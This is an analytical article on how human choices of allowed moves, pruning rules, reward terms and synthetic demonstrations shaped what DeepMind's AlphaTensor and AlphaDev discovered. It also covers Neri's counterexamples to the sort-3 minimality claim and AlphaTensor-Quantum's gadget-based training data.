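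F also excluded nothing in arithmetic modulo 2, since it contained both 0 and 1. AlphaTensor's best algorithm for 4×4 matrices used 47 multiplications in that arithmetic and 49 in ordinary arithmetic, where F excluded all fractions and all whole numbers above 2 or below −2. This does not prove that F caused the difference, because a tensor's rank can also depend on the arithmetic.

Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert the 47-multiplication methods to ordinary arithmetic by turning each 1 into either 1 or −1. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a set of conditions, proved that no choice of signs would work. But the test kept every 0 as 0, so it did not rule out a conversion with other entries, such as 2, which also becomes 0 in arithmetic modulo 2.

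Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that fixing F in advance "can possibly lead to missing out on efficient algorithms", and they suggest that a future version could search for F itself. Their published ablations remove other components but do not vary F, so they do not show how much the restriction hurt the results. F did not fully limit the coefficients, because games played in other coordinates produced some methods with entries as low as −4. The worry was justified, since researchers later used coefficients outside F to find a 4×4 method with 48 multiplications. In ordinary arithmetic, then, F goes beyond the practical limits that the middle reading allows.

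Choosing F can also take design work. In one experiment, Fawzi and colleagues looked for approximate methods whose error approaches zero as a quantity ε does. They wrote a new F with 51 expressions in ε. They also banned moves that could make no progress and, for simplicity, moves that produced certain high powers of 1/ε.

### AlphaDev's instructions

AlphaDev wrote programs for x86 processors, which are used in most desktop computers. Mankowitz and colleagues gave it a subset of the x86 instructions, mainly copies, comparisons, conditional moves and jumps. For programs without branches, their formal definition includes only *mov*, *cmp* and four conditional moves, which depend on whether the last comparison gave "less", "less or equal", "greater" or "greater or equal". A program made of these instructions cannot add, compute a memory address or repeat a step, but it can compare and copy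 values, which is all a sorting network needs. By choosing these instructions, people ensured in advance that any fixed sort AlphaDev found would closely resemble a sorting network.

The designers changed the instructions available to AlphaDev to suit the task. They also trained it on VarInt, a routine that unpacks numbers stored in a compact format used by Google. Mankowitz and colleagues report that it learned to test and clear a bit in VarInt with a single *add* instruction. The branchless sorting programs had no *add* instruction.

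*Towards Porting Operating Systems with Program Synthesis* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much such a subset removes. Its description of 64-bit x86 processors allows about 2^(74.7n) programs of n instructions, or 3 × 10²² options for each instruction. For sort 3, with three memory locations and four registers, AlphaDev had only 96 options: 36 ways to copy a value between two registers or between a register and memory, 12 ways to compare two registers, and 48 conditional moves between registers. The comparison is not exact, because the x86 description served a different purpose.

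### The six pruning rules

Mankowitz and colleagues cut this space further with six rules. They said the rules speed up training by removing illegal instructions and programs that differ only in unimportant ways, but they gave no figures for training without the rules. They marked two of the rules as concerning illegal instructions.

| Rule | What it mainly removes | Can it remove a useful program? |
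|---|---|---|
| Read memory locations in order | Duplicates | Not for fixed sorts |
| Start using registers in order | Duplicates | No |
| Do not compare, or conditionally move to, a memory location (marked illegal) | Illegal instructions | Yes, if it covers comparing a register with memory |
| Read and write each memory location only once | Duplicates, but also distinct legal programs | Yes |
| Do not use a register before it holds a value (marked illegal) | Programs with unpredictable results | Yes, with instructions outside AlphaDev's subset |
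| Do not make two comparisons in a row | Programs with a wasted step | No |

The rule about register order is harmless because the registers are interchangeable. A program that uses four of them has 24 versions that differ only in the registers' names, and AlphaDev needs to find only one of them. The ban on consecutive comparisons is also harmless, because each comparison overwrites the result of the previous one. Deleting the first of two in a row gives a shorter program that does the same thing.

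Requiring programs to read memory in order is harmless for fixed sorts, because a sorting program gives the same output whatever order its inputs arrive in. If a program reads the third location first, one can relabel its reads so that it starts with the first location, and it will still sort correctly. This works as long as the program does all its reading before it writes anything. A program that may write to each location only once has to read everything first, because each of its outputs depends on all the inputs. The argument fails for variable sorts, where some locations may lie beyond the end of the list.

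The rules marked "illegal" are broader than the processor's own. An x86 program cannot compare two memory locations directly or make a conditional move into memory, but it can compare a register with a memory location, which the rule as worded also appears to forbid. The processor also allows a program to read a register that it has not yet filled, though the value already there is usually useless.

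Limiting each memory location to one read and one write is, in principle, the most restrictive rule. It prevents a program from using memory as working space or reloading an original value after overwriting the copy in a register.

However, some of the programs that Mankowitz and colleagues published break the rules. The 17-instruction listing for sort 3 reads the third location twice and the first location last, and a 20-instruction listing has two comparisons in a row. The designers probably did not apply all six rules in every run. The exceptions did not make the 17-instruction program shorter, because replacing the repeated read with a copy from a register and relabelling the reads gives a program of the same length that obeys every rule.

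### A tighter space for larger sorts

For sorts of six to eight items, Mankowitz and colleagues added another restriction, this time to make programs easier to check. Counting ties, six items can be arranged in 4,683 orders and eight items in 545,835. Testing every candidate program on all of these orders would have been too slow.

Under the zero-one principle, a sorting network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers, so 256 tests are enough for eight items. But the principle does not always hold for assembly programs. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1.

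Mankowitz and colleagues therefore allowed a conditional move only if the principle would still hold. If the last comparison found two equal values, the source and destination of the move both had to hold that value. The agent could check this condition using only lists of zeros and ones. The researchers conceded that the restriction might exclude the best programs, but it let them go from sorting six items to sorting eight with similar computing resources. The resulting programs were three instructions shorter than the human benchmark for six items, two shorter for seven and one shorter for eight.

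### Was 17 the minimum?

After AlphaDev found its 17-instruction program for sort 3, Mankowitz and colleagues tried to prove by brute force that it was the shortest possible. They reported that they had to enumerate about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with pruning, and that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3". They considered the approach infeasible for sort 4 and above.

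The figure of 10³² fits the small set of instructions described above, since 96 options at each of 16 steps give about 5 × 10³¹ programs. Testing them all in three days would have required running about 4 × 10²⁶ programs per second, which no computer could do, so the pruning must have eliminated nearly all of them without a test. The proof therefore holds only for the instructions allowed and only if the pruning was sound.

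Neri, an independent researcher, showed in 2023 that the claim is false as worded. His first counterexample is a 14-instruction program with a loop. It loads the first two numbers into registers, puts them in order, and compares the larger with the third number, which is still in memory. If the larger is no greater than the third, the program writes its results and stops. Otherwise it swaps the two and goes back to the start of the loop.

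On the input 3, 2, 1, the program orders the first two numbers as 2, 3 and compares 3 with 1. Because 3 is greater, it swaps them, leaving 3 in memory and 2 and 1 in the registers. The second pass orders these as 1, 2, and the loop ends because 2 is less than 3. The code is short, but the processor carries out 10 instructions if the loop runs once and 20 if it runs twice.

This program contains jumps, so it is outside the branchless space. It also compares a register with a memory location, which AlphaDev's rules appear to forbid, and reads the third location more than once.

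Neri anticipated the reply that DeepMind's claim was meant only for branchless programs, and added a branchless program with 15 instructions. It loads the three numbers a, b and c and checks whether b is less than a, whether c is less than b, and whether c is less than a. It combines the results into a single number and uses that to look up, in a table of 24 entries, where each input belongs. For the input 3, 1, 2, the results are yes, no and yes, and the table puts the 3 last, the 1 first and the 2 in the middle.

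This program falls outside AlphaDev's action space in several ways. Three of its instructions, *sbb*, *adc* and *movsb*, are not in the branchless subset, and it writes to memory addresses it calculates as it runs. It also begins building its combined number in a register it has never set. This is safe because *sbb* subtracts the register from itself, which cancels the old value and leaves only the result of the last comparison.

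Neri's second program has two weaknesses as a counterexample. It does part of the sorting with a table that a person prepared, which isn't counted in the 15 instructions. It also uses *sbb* and *adc*, which rely on a flag that treats all numbers as unsigned, so it can put a negative number after a positive one. It still sorts non-negative numbers correctly, which is enough to refute the claim for those numbers. The 17-instruction program may well be the shortest, but only among programs built from the moves DeepMind allowed.

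### Neri's timings

Neri also timed AlphaDev's program against a straightforward C++ function, rather than against either of these two. He claimed no originality for the function, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. Three numbers can be in 13 different orders, counting ties. Neri drew 32,768 cases at random from these orders, timed both programs on them, and subtracted the time taken just to read the cases.

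AlphaDev's program took longer than the C++ function in all six of his comparisons, by 6, 7 and 18 per cent with the clang compiler and by 24, 25 and 29 per cent with gcc. Some of the gap may be because he inserted AlphaDev's instructions as fixed assembly, which a compiler cannot rearrange, while the compiler was free to optimise the C++ function.

The restricted moves probably do not explain this result. Neri's function uses the same kinds of operation as a sorting network, so AlphaDev could have built something very similar. AlphaDev was rewarded for using fewer instructions, but on Neri's machines the program with fewer instructions was slower.

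### What a restriction buys and costs

Restricting the moves can make a complete search possible. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) established the minimum length of a branchless program for sort 4, a case that Mankowitz and colleagues had considered out of reach for brute force. Ullrich and Hack also listed every correct program for a smaller case. Their search ran on an ordinary laptop and was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev on a cluster of specialised chips.

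Ullrich and Hack distinguish between heuristics that always keep a best solution and cuts that may lose it. AlphaDev's rules on register order and consecutive comparisons are of the first kind. The choice of instructions, and F in ordinary arithmetic, may exclude the best solution, and training cannot recover what they exclude.

A complete search gives a definite answer about the space it covers. AlphaTensor's search of the 4×4 game was far from complete, since a single move has more options than there were programs in the entire brute-force search for sort 3. AlphaTensor found no method with 48 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, which could mean either that no such method exists with the entries it could use or that the agent missed one.

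## Cost functions: what the systems were asked to minimise

The allowed moves determine which answers a system can reach, and the score determines how it ranks them. People chose every term in the scores of both games. Some terms define the goal, such as using few multiplications. Others guide the agent towards it by giving useful feedback on failed attempts.

A term in the cost function is part of the goal if removing it could change which correct answer scores best. If removing it would affect only failed attempts or the speed of learning, the term is shaping. The difference matters because every learner needs a goal, whereas shaping can include human advice about how to reach one.

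### The penalty for an unfinished table

AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so a finished game of 49 moves scores −49. A game that reaches the limit of 125 moves with nonzero numbers still in the table also receives a final penalty. This penalty is an upper bound on the rank of what is left, because finding the exact rank of a three-dimensional table is the problem that the game poses. To get the bound, Fawzi and colleagues cut the table into flat slices and added up the matrix ranks of the slices, which a computer can calculate quickly. The matrix rank of a slice is the smallest number of simple grids, each made by multiplying one column by one row, that add up to it.

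In the opening table for 2×2 matrices, the slice for c₁ is a 4×4 grid with a row for each a and a column for each b. It has 1s at (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₃). These are in different rows and columns, so the slice has rank 2. The other three slices also have rank 2, so the bound is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. 4×4 matrices give 16 slices. Each output is a sum of four products, so each slice has four 1s in separate rows and columns and therefore has rank 4. The bound is 16 × 4 = 64.

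Both figures equal the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method. A player free to use any numbers can clear a slice of rank r in r moves without changing the other slices, so the bound is the number of moves needed to clear the table slice by slice. A player who ended a 4×4 game with the table as it began would score −125 − 64 = −189. Careless play can score even lower, because each of the 16 slices can have a rank of up to 16, so the penalty can reach 256.

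Fawzi and colleagues wanted to ensure that the agent could never gain by deliberately running out of moves. Without a penalty, the agent would lose only five more points from a hopeless position at move 120, and the network would learn to rate that position above a promising one at move 80. A fixed penalty of one point would have been enough to rank every finished game above every unfinished one, since the worst finished game scores −125. Grading the penalty is therefore shaping, since failures that came closer to finishing lose fewer points.

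The slice bound would be a poor guide in the middle of a game. Strassen's seven moves take it from 8 to 10, then to 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. If the designers had rewarded the agent after each move for lowering the bound, they would have penalised the first move of the best possible method. They applied the bound only to games that ran out of moves, so a game that reaches 0 in time isn't penalised for raising it along the way.

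For the task in arithmetic modulo 17, Fawzi and colleagues added another kind of shaping. The player can write the same simple tensor in 256 ways by rescaling the three lists, so they deducted half a point whenever the first non-zero entry of **u** or **v** was not 1. They also deducted 1/64 of a point for each pair of consecutive moves that broke a fixed order. Any method can be rewritten to avoid both deductions, so the best possible score stayed the same, but the agent had fewer versions of each answer to learn.

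### What the move count leaves out

AlphaTensor's reward counted moves and ignored additions and rounding errors, so its 49-multiplication methods for 4×4 matrices vary widely in both. Their lists contain between 455 and 636 non-zero entries, and more entries generally mean more additions. One of the two quantities that bound the rounding error ranges from 136 to 1,046, compared with 144 for Strassen-square, which is Strassen's method applied twice. One of the new methods is slightly better than Strassen-square on both quantities, although the reward did not encourage this.

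Fawzi and colleagues had AlphaTensor's network forecast a range of possible scores for each position, and the search used the average of the most optimistic quarter. They chose this because TensorGame involves no chance and they wanted one excellent game more than a good average.

### Rewarding speed on a real chip

Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, so Fawzi and colleagues also trained AlphaTensor to reduce running time on two chips common in machine learning, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor (GPU) and Google's second-generation tensor processing unit (TPU). AlphaTensor looked for the fastest way to multiply two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns, by cutting each into a 4×4 grid of blocks and combining them.

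In their main text they describe the extra reward as the negative of the running time. The formula in the supplement by Fawzi and colleagues is a ratio. A game that ends with a correct method earns a bonus of

5 × (running time of Strassen-square ÷ running time of the new method − 0.8)

A method that ties with Strassen-square has a ratio of 1 and earns 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 point. A ratio of 1.1 earns 1.5 points. Subtracting 0.8 lowers the score of every finished game by the same amount, so it doesn't change which method scores best.

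The first correct methods that AlphaTensor finds use far too many multiplications to be fast, so the researchers set the weight of the running-time bonus to 0 and raised it to 5 only once the agent was finding methods with few multiplications. Until then, the deduction of one point per move guided the training. They kept that deduction to the end, explaining that running time alone might be enough in theory but that combining the two helps the agent learn.

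The move count in this experiment was meant as shaping, but it still affects the goal. One extra multiplication lowers the score by one point, and the ratio has to rise by 0.2 to make up for it. A method with 49 multiplications and a ratio of 1.04 would score −47.8. A method with 50 multiplications and a ratio of 1.14 would run nearly 10 per cent faster but score −48.3, so the agent would learn to prefer the slower one. AlphaTensor's gains over Strassen-square were only a few per cent, so in practice the bonus served to choose among methods with 49 multiplications.

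### Timing the methods

Such small gains were hard to measure. When the researchers timed a single method repeatedly on GPUs, its apparent advantage over Strassen-square varied from 4 to 11.6 per cent, mainly because the chips change their clock speed as they run. So they timed Strassen-square directly after each timing of the new method, when the clock speed was likely to be similar, and took the ratio of the two times. They did this four times and used the median ratio.

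Each timing covered six multiplications, each of which needed the result of the one before, so the chip could not run them in parallel. The researchers timed the most promising methods on several servers and used the median. They used two servers for methods that beat 75 per cent of those seen so far, five for those that beat 90 per cent and 17 for those that beat 95 per cent.

The search looks at too many positions to time a method at each one. Fawzi and colleagues therefore added two outputs to the network that learned to predict the timing bonus from finished games. The search combined this prediction with the usual forecast of the number of moves.

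### "Zero prior hardware knowledge"

Fawzi and colleagues wrote that AlphaTensor found these methods "with zero prior hardware knowledge". This is true of the agent, which received no description of either chip and learned about them only through the timings. A person counting operations would probably have rejected its methods because they use more additions than Strassen-square, but the compiler can merge those additions efficiently with other operations.

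Using Strassen-square in the reward barely weakens the claim. The agent received a ratio but no information about how the human method works, so the method was neither an example nor a starting solution. On a chip with a constant clock speed, a fixed number of seconds could have replaced Strassen-square's runtime in the ratio.

The software around AlphaTensor also contained a great deal of human knowledge about hardware. The researchers chose not to apply the 4×4 method repeatedly, so that the chips could use existing, highly efficient routines for blocks 2,048 wide. A compiler for JAX, a Python library for machine learning, determined which operations to merge and in what order to run them. The researchers also did not count the time taken to move data to the chip or to split the matrices into blocks.

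The table gives the speed-ups over each chip's standard multiplication routine, in per cent.

| Matrix size | GPU: Strassen-square | GPU: AlphaTensor | TPU: Strassen-square | TPU: AlphaTensor, trained on 8,192 | TPU: AlphaTensor, trained on 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 16,384 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| 20,480 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 | 15.8 |

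On the GPU, Strassen's idea alone gives 21.3 of the 23.9 per cent gain for the largest matrices. The TPU results show more clearly that the reward influenced what AlphaTensor found, since each method did better than the other at the matrix size it was optimised for. The chip also mattered. The methods gained 8.5 and 10.3 per cent on the chips they were optimised for, but only 2.8 and 4.4 per cent when the researchers swapped the chips.

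Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suspected in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the GPU result reflected quirks of the compiler, in an area that computer scientists had not aggressively optimised. Fawzi and colleagues' explanation partly supports him, since they say the methods suit their particular compiler. They also acknowledge that custom code can often beat JAX. The agent improved the speed it was rewarded for, but that speed was measured on one chip with one compiler, so the gains may not carry over to other software.

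### Partial credit in AssemblyGame

In TensorGame, reducing the table to all zeros guarantees that the multiplication method is correct. AssemblyGame has no such signal, so its reward depends on testing the program after each move. Daniel Mankowitz told The Next Web (2023) that the agent earns rewards for "finding more and more of these sequences that are sorted correctly".

This partial credit is shaping, because every fully correct program earns all of it. In the eight-instruction program for two numbers shown earlier, the inputs can be in ascending order, in descending order or tied. These three cases contain six items to place, and four are already in the right place before the program runs. The count stays at four through the first six instructions, which don't change memory, then rises to five when the program writes its first result and to six when it writes its second. Partial credit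 helps the agent find the last two instructions, but the agent still has to find the first six without any increase in the count.

Mankowitz and colleagues tried three measures of incorrectness for AlphaDev-S, a version that makes random edits to a program instead of learning. The measures were the share of items in the wrong place, the square root of that share, and the square root of the number of misplaced items. The last worked best. In the two-number example, it falls from √2 (about 1.41) to 1 and then to 0, so correcting the last item lowers it more than correcting the one before.

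AlphaDev-S adds this measure to the program's length, multiplied by a weight. Mankowitz and colleagues found the best weights through extensive tuning, and these ranged from 0.01 to 5 across the different sorts. Among correct programs, the shortest has the lowest cost whatever the weight, so the weight only affects how the search trades length against correctness along the way.

### Every order, or only zeros and ones

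A complete set of tests is possible for the fixed sorts. A program that only compares and copies numbers treats 3, 1, 2 the same way as 70, 5, 12, so it needs only one test for each possible order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, six with all three different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all equal. Ties need their own tests because a program may handle different numbers correctly but equal ones wrongly.

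| Items | Orders without ties | Orders with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

The last column shows how few tests the zero-one principle would require. The principle has a short proof for ordinary sorting networks. Suppose a network sorts every list of zeros and ones but puts a 7 before a 4 on some other list. If we replace every number that is at least 7 with 1 and every smaller number with 0, the comparators arrange the zeros and ones in the same pattern as the original numbers, because each comparator puts the smaller of two values first. The network would put a 1 before a 0, which contradicts the assumption that it sorts every list of zeros and ones.

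Conditional moves can break this argument. Suppose a program compares 1 with 2 and, because 1 is less, copies a 3 over a 1. Now replace numbers of at least 3 with 1 and the rest with 0. The program compares 0 with 0 and copies nothing, because they are equal. The location held a 3 in the original run, so it should now hold a 1, but it holds a 0 because the test with zeros and ones missed the copy.

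The theorem that Mankowitz and colleagues proved excludes such cases. It requires both values in a conditional move, the one copied and the one it would replace, to lie between the two values last compared. If replacing numbers with zeros and ones makes the compared values equal, it makes the other two equal as well, so copying has no effect.

Checking this condition directly would again require a run on every order. A second theorem replaces it with a stricter condition that can be checked using only zeros and ones. This stricter condition is the restriction on conditional moves described in the section on action spaces. The number of tests fell from 4,683 to 64 for six items and from 47,293 to 128 for seven. This human mathematics gave the agent no information about how to sort, but it greatly reduced the computation needed to calculate the reward.

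### When shorter stopped meaning faster

Counting instructions is quick and exact, but people want sorting programs to be fast, and length is only a proxy for speed. To test how good a proxy it is, Mankowitz and colleagues had AlphaDev-S generate correct programs of various lengths, timed them, and calculated the correlation between length and latency. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

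The correlation between program length and running time was 1.00 for sort 3 and sort 4, and at least 0.98 for sorts 5 to 7. The researchers had too few programs for sort 8 and assumed that the pattern would hold. But for the variable sorts, the correlation was 0.65 for up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster.

Branches explain the change. An extra instruction nearly always adds time to a branchless program, but a program with branches may skip most of its instructions for a given input, and a longer one can include a quick route for each case. Rewarding short programs would therefore not have reliably produced fast variable sorts. The programs in Google DeepMind's code repository, *AlphaDev* (2023), fit this explanation. The variable sorts released there have 25, 57 and 80 instructions, although AlphaDev had found versions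 with 21, 37 and 63.

Even for branchless programs, the correlations cover only programs from one search method, timed with DeepMind's own set-up. In Neri's timings, an 18-instruction function ran faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction program, so the shorter of two programs from different sources may not be the faster one.

### Measuring latency

For the variable sorts, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced length with measured latency. They built a separate timing service that spread the measurements across ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison. Each measurement used the processor's clock counter to time a program on 10,000 random inputs, which for sort 3 meant 30,000 random numbers. The system collected 1,000 measurements and took the fifth percentile, the value that only 5 per cent of them fall below. The researchers chose a low figure because they assumed that most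 disturbances, such as an interruption by another program, can only make a program look slower.

Timing every program the search considered would have taken far too long. This was unworkable for AlphaDev-S, which needs a new score after every edit, so the researchers had it minimise program length and timed its correct programs at the end. AlphaDev avoided the problem by learning to predict latency.

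AlphaDev's network has two value heads, one that predicts a program's correctness and one that predicts its latency. The researchers trained the latency head on measured times. During the search, AlphaDev relied on these predictions and needed real timings for fewer than one in 50,000 of the programs it generated. Mankowitz and colleagues report that two heads worked substantially better than one when the goal was real latency, but they give no figures. AlphaTensor similarly used extra outputs to predict its timing bonus, and in both systems the added predictions changed how the agent learned about the goal but left the goal unchanged.

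### VarInt and a coding problem

The choice of tests can become part of the goal, as it did with VarInt, Google's routine for unpacking numbers. The format stores a number in groups of seven bits, lowest first, and adds a bit at the front of each group to indicate whether another follows. It stores 300 as 10101100 00000010. The first byte begins with 1, so the routine reads on, and the second begins with 0, so it stops. Removing those two bits and reversing the order of the groups gives 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

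The routine in the experiment handles inputs of up to five bytes, which can hold 35 bits of data, enough for about 34 billion numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues tested programs on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. AlphaDev's program had 27 instructions against the human benchmark's 31, and was about three times as fast on single values. But the reward measured correctness only on those 80 inputs, so a perfect score does not by itself prove the program correct, whereas passing all 13 tests does prove a sort 3 program correct.

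The researchers also gave AlphaDev Buttons, a problem from a collection of programming contest problems, with a correct human solution as the benchmark. For this problem, they generated every possible input and its answer. AlphaDev's program has 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took about 12 per cent less time. It replaces multiplications, which are slow, with additions and subtractions. A reward for short programs would have steered the agent away from this solution.

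Later work on improving assembly code has kept the two-part reward for correctness and speed. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes language models trained this way on programs averaging 130 lines. It measures success by the speed-up over code already optimised by a standard compiler, so the baseline is again a product of human work, much like Strassen-square in AlphaTensor's bonus.

### Which terms state the goal

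| Term | Classification |
|---|---|
| AlphaTensor: one point off per move | Goal when the aim is few multiplications; meant as shaping when the aim is speed |
| AlphaTensor: slice-rank penalty | Shaping, beyond the point needed to rank unfinished games last |
| AlphaTensor: deductions for the form and order of moves | Shaping |
| AlphaTensor: ratio of running times | Goal |
| AlphaTensor: late start of the timing bonus | Shaping |
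| AlphaDev: passing every test | Goal |
| AlphaDev: partial credit | Shaping |
| AlphaDev: program length | Stand-in for speed |
| AlphaDev: measured latency | Goal |

None of the shaping terms rewards resemblance to a known solution. There is no extra reward for using a move from Strassen's method in AlphaTensor or for building a comparator in AlphaDev. All the shaping terms therefore fit the loose reading of "tabula rasa". The goals also fit the middle reading, but the slice-rank penalty fits it less well because its graded part encodes knowledge about tensors that goes beyond the rules of the game.

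Program length is harder to classify. Using it as a proxy for speed relies on human knowledge that a branchless program with fewer instructions usually runs faster on a processor. Mankowitz and colleagues had to find out themselves where this stops being true, because an agent rewarded only for short programs gets no signal when those programs become slower.

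## Synthetic demonstrations in AlphaTensor

At the start of training, AlphaTensor's network fills its lists more or less at random, and random moves almost never reduce the table to zeros. The slice-rank penalty ranks failures by how bad they are, but it gives the network no example of a solved game. Fawzi and colleagues therefore trained the network to imitate synthetic demonstrations, which are solved games generated by a program, as well as to learn from its own play. When they removed components one at a time, performance fell most without the demonstrations.

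### Easy to build, hard to take apart

Splitting a three-dimensional table into as few simple tensors as possible is very hard in general. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*, proved that many natural questions about such tables are NP-hard, so a fast method for answering them in every case would also solve a vast family of other problems that have no known fast general method. By contrast, efficient ways to find the rank of a flat table have been known for over two centuries.

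NP-hardness is a property of the problem as a whole, so it doesn't imply that any particular table is difficult. But the tables for matrix multiplication have been difficult in practice. When Fawzi and colleagues published their work, nobody knew the smallest number of multiplications needed even for 3×3 matrices.

Building a tensor from simpler ones takes only multiplication and addition. A program picks some simple tensors and adds them up, which gives it a new tensor and one way to decompose it. Similarly, someone who scrambles a Rubik's cube and writes down every twist can solve it by undoing the twists in reverse order.

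### How the generator works

The supplement by Fawzi and colleagues gives the procedure for ordinary arithmetic:

1. Choose a length R from 1 to 125, with every length equally likely. The upper end is the same as the move limit in the game.
2. For each of the R terms, fill in the lists **u**, **v** and **w**. Draw every entry independently: 0 with probability 0.8, 1 and −1 with probability 0.099 each, and 2 and −2 with probability 0.001 each.
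3. If any of the three lists contains only zeros, draw the term again, because subtracting it would change nothing and waste a move.
4. Add up the R terms and store the resulting table with the terms that produced it.

The program repeated this until it had 5 million demonstrations. For 4×4 matrices, which need lists of 16 entries, step 3 rejects about 8 per cent of terms.

A tiny case shows what comes out. Suppose that the lists have two entries each, that R is 2, and that the program draws these terms:

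| Term | **u** | **v** | **w** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first term puts a 1 in cell (1, 1, 2) and a −1 in cell (1, 2, 2). The second puts a 1 in cells (1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2). The −1 and the 1 in cell (1, 2, 2) cancel, so the finished table holds four 1s and four 0s. A player who cleared one cell at a time would need four moves, while the stored answer uses two. Nothing in the table shows that one of the lists contained a −1.

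In training, the network receives the finished table and learns to give the first term a high probability. It then receives what remains after that term and learns to propose the second. A demonstration with R terms supplies R positions, each with a correct next move. Demonstrations average 63 terms, so the collection contains about 315 million positions.

Short problems are the most common in the synthetic demonstrations. Each of the 5 million demonstrations includes a table with one term left, but only about 1 million include a table with exactly 100 terms left. The network therefore trains most on positions near the end, which are also the easiest to learn.

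### Random tables and the real target

The target table for 4×4 matrices has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, of which 64 hold a 1 and the rest hold 0. In a random term of the same width, each list has 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 non-zero entries on average, so the term fills about 3.2³ ≈ 33 cells, or 36 after the rejections. Allowing for overlaps and cancellations, a sum of 49 random terms fills roughly 1,300 cells, about twenty times as many as the target.

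The gap is even wider in modular arithmetic, where Fawzi and colleagues drew 0 and 1 with equal probability. One term there fills about an eighth of the table, or 512 cells, and a sum of 49 terms fills about half. AlphaTensor's random changes of coordinates make the real targets fuller, but only by a factor of two or three for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic.

The individual moves in the demonstrations resemble matrix multiplication much more than the tables do. A 49-move method for 4×4 matrices has 49 × 48 = 2,352 entries. In AlphaTensor's methods for ordinary arithmetic, 19 to 27 per cent of these are non-zero, and in Strassen-square 18 per cent. The generator's 20 per cent is close to all of these. A network that imitates the demonstrations therefore learns to write lists with about the same share of non-zero entries as those in good algorithms, even though the demonstration tables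 look nothing like matrix multiplication.

### The training mix

| Source of training positions | First 10,000 steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic demonstrations | 90% | 25% |
| Self-play | 10% | 70% |
| Best earlier games | 0% | 5% |

A full run lasted 600,000 steps, so demonstrations dominated the data for less than 2 per cent of the run and made up a quarter of it for the rest. At 2,048 positions per step, the network trained on about 320 million demonstration positions, close to the number in the collection. It therefore saw each one about once on average and had little opportunity to memorise them.

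The demonstrations could teach the network to use few moves, but not to find methods that run fast on a particular chip. Their random tables do not correspond to matrix multiplication, so Fawzi and colleagues set the running-time bonus for demonstrations to zero and did not use them to train the outputs that predict that bonus.

### What happened without them

Fawzi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, disabling one component each time.

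| Component removed | Fewest multiplications found |
|---|---|
| None (full system) | 49 |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 64 |
| Self-play | 60 |
| Change of basis (playing in different coordinates) | 58 |
| Signed permutations (reordering the network's input and flipping signs) | 53 |
| Retraining on the best games | 52 |
| Quantile value head (replaced by another way of forecasting the score) | 52 |

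Without demonstrations, AlphaTensor learned to finish the game but did no better than the schoolbook method's 64 multiplications. One round of Strassen's method on 2×2 blocks, with the schoolbook method inside each block, needs 7 × 8 = 56. Neither the version without self-play nor the version without changes of basis got down to even 56.

In the test without self-play, Fawzi and colleagues trained the network on demonstrations alone, then used it to guide tree search on the real target. The network had never trained on a matrix multiplication table, yet it helped the search save four multiplications. Self-play without demonstrations saved none, and the two together saved fifteen. Demonstrations seem to have made the network good enough to learn from its own games, and self-play then adapted it to a target unlike the random tables.

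The table cannot be used to divide the credit between components. The six losses add up to 45 multiplications, three times the 15 that the full system saves over the schoolbook method. The losses can exceed the total gain because the components depend on each other, so removing any one of several can eliminate most of the gain.

Each row also gives a single number, with no indication of how much the result varies between runs. The large gaps are probably real, but the difference between 52 and 53 may be due to chance. Fawzi and colleagues do not say what replaced the demonstrations in the training mix, or whether a longer run without them would have passed 64. The description of one row refers to retraining on the best games 10 per cent of the time, but the supplement's list of settings gives 5 per cent.

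The table has no row for a different generator, such as one with fuller lists or shorter demonstrations. It also omits the range of targets, which mattered in modular arithmetic. An agent trained on all sizes up to 5×5 found the 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, while an agent trained only on 4×4 found nothing better than 49.

### The same test on quantum circuits

*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen et al., 2024) adapted AlphaTensor's method to circuits for quantum computers. The resulting system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, tries to reduce the number of T gates, operations that require especially large resources on an error-corrected quantum computer. It represents the circuit as a three-dimensional table of 0s and 1s. Each move is a single list that is used for all three dimensions and stands for one T gate.

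AlphaTensor-Quantum also trained on 5 million random demonstrations with 1 to 125 terms. This time people added known constructions called "gadgets" to the demonstrations. Quantum engineers designed gadgets to replace certain groups of T gates with something that uses fewer resources. In the largest group, the player makes seven moves, which are three independent lists **a**, **b** and **c**, followed by **a** + **b**, **a** + **c**, **a** + **b** + **c** and **b** + **c**. Together they count as only two moves.

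The generator overwrote parts of the random answers with gadget patterns. Nine in ten demonstrations were to contain at least one gadget, and some had as many as fifteen. Elsewhere in the paper, Ruiz and colleagues write that the system gets information about gadgets only from the reward. This claim is hard to reconcile with demonstrations designed to help the network recognise gadgets.

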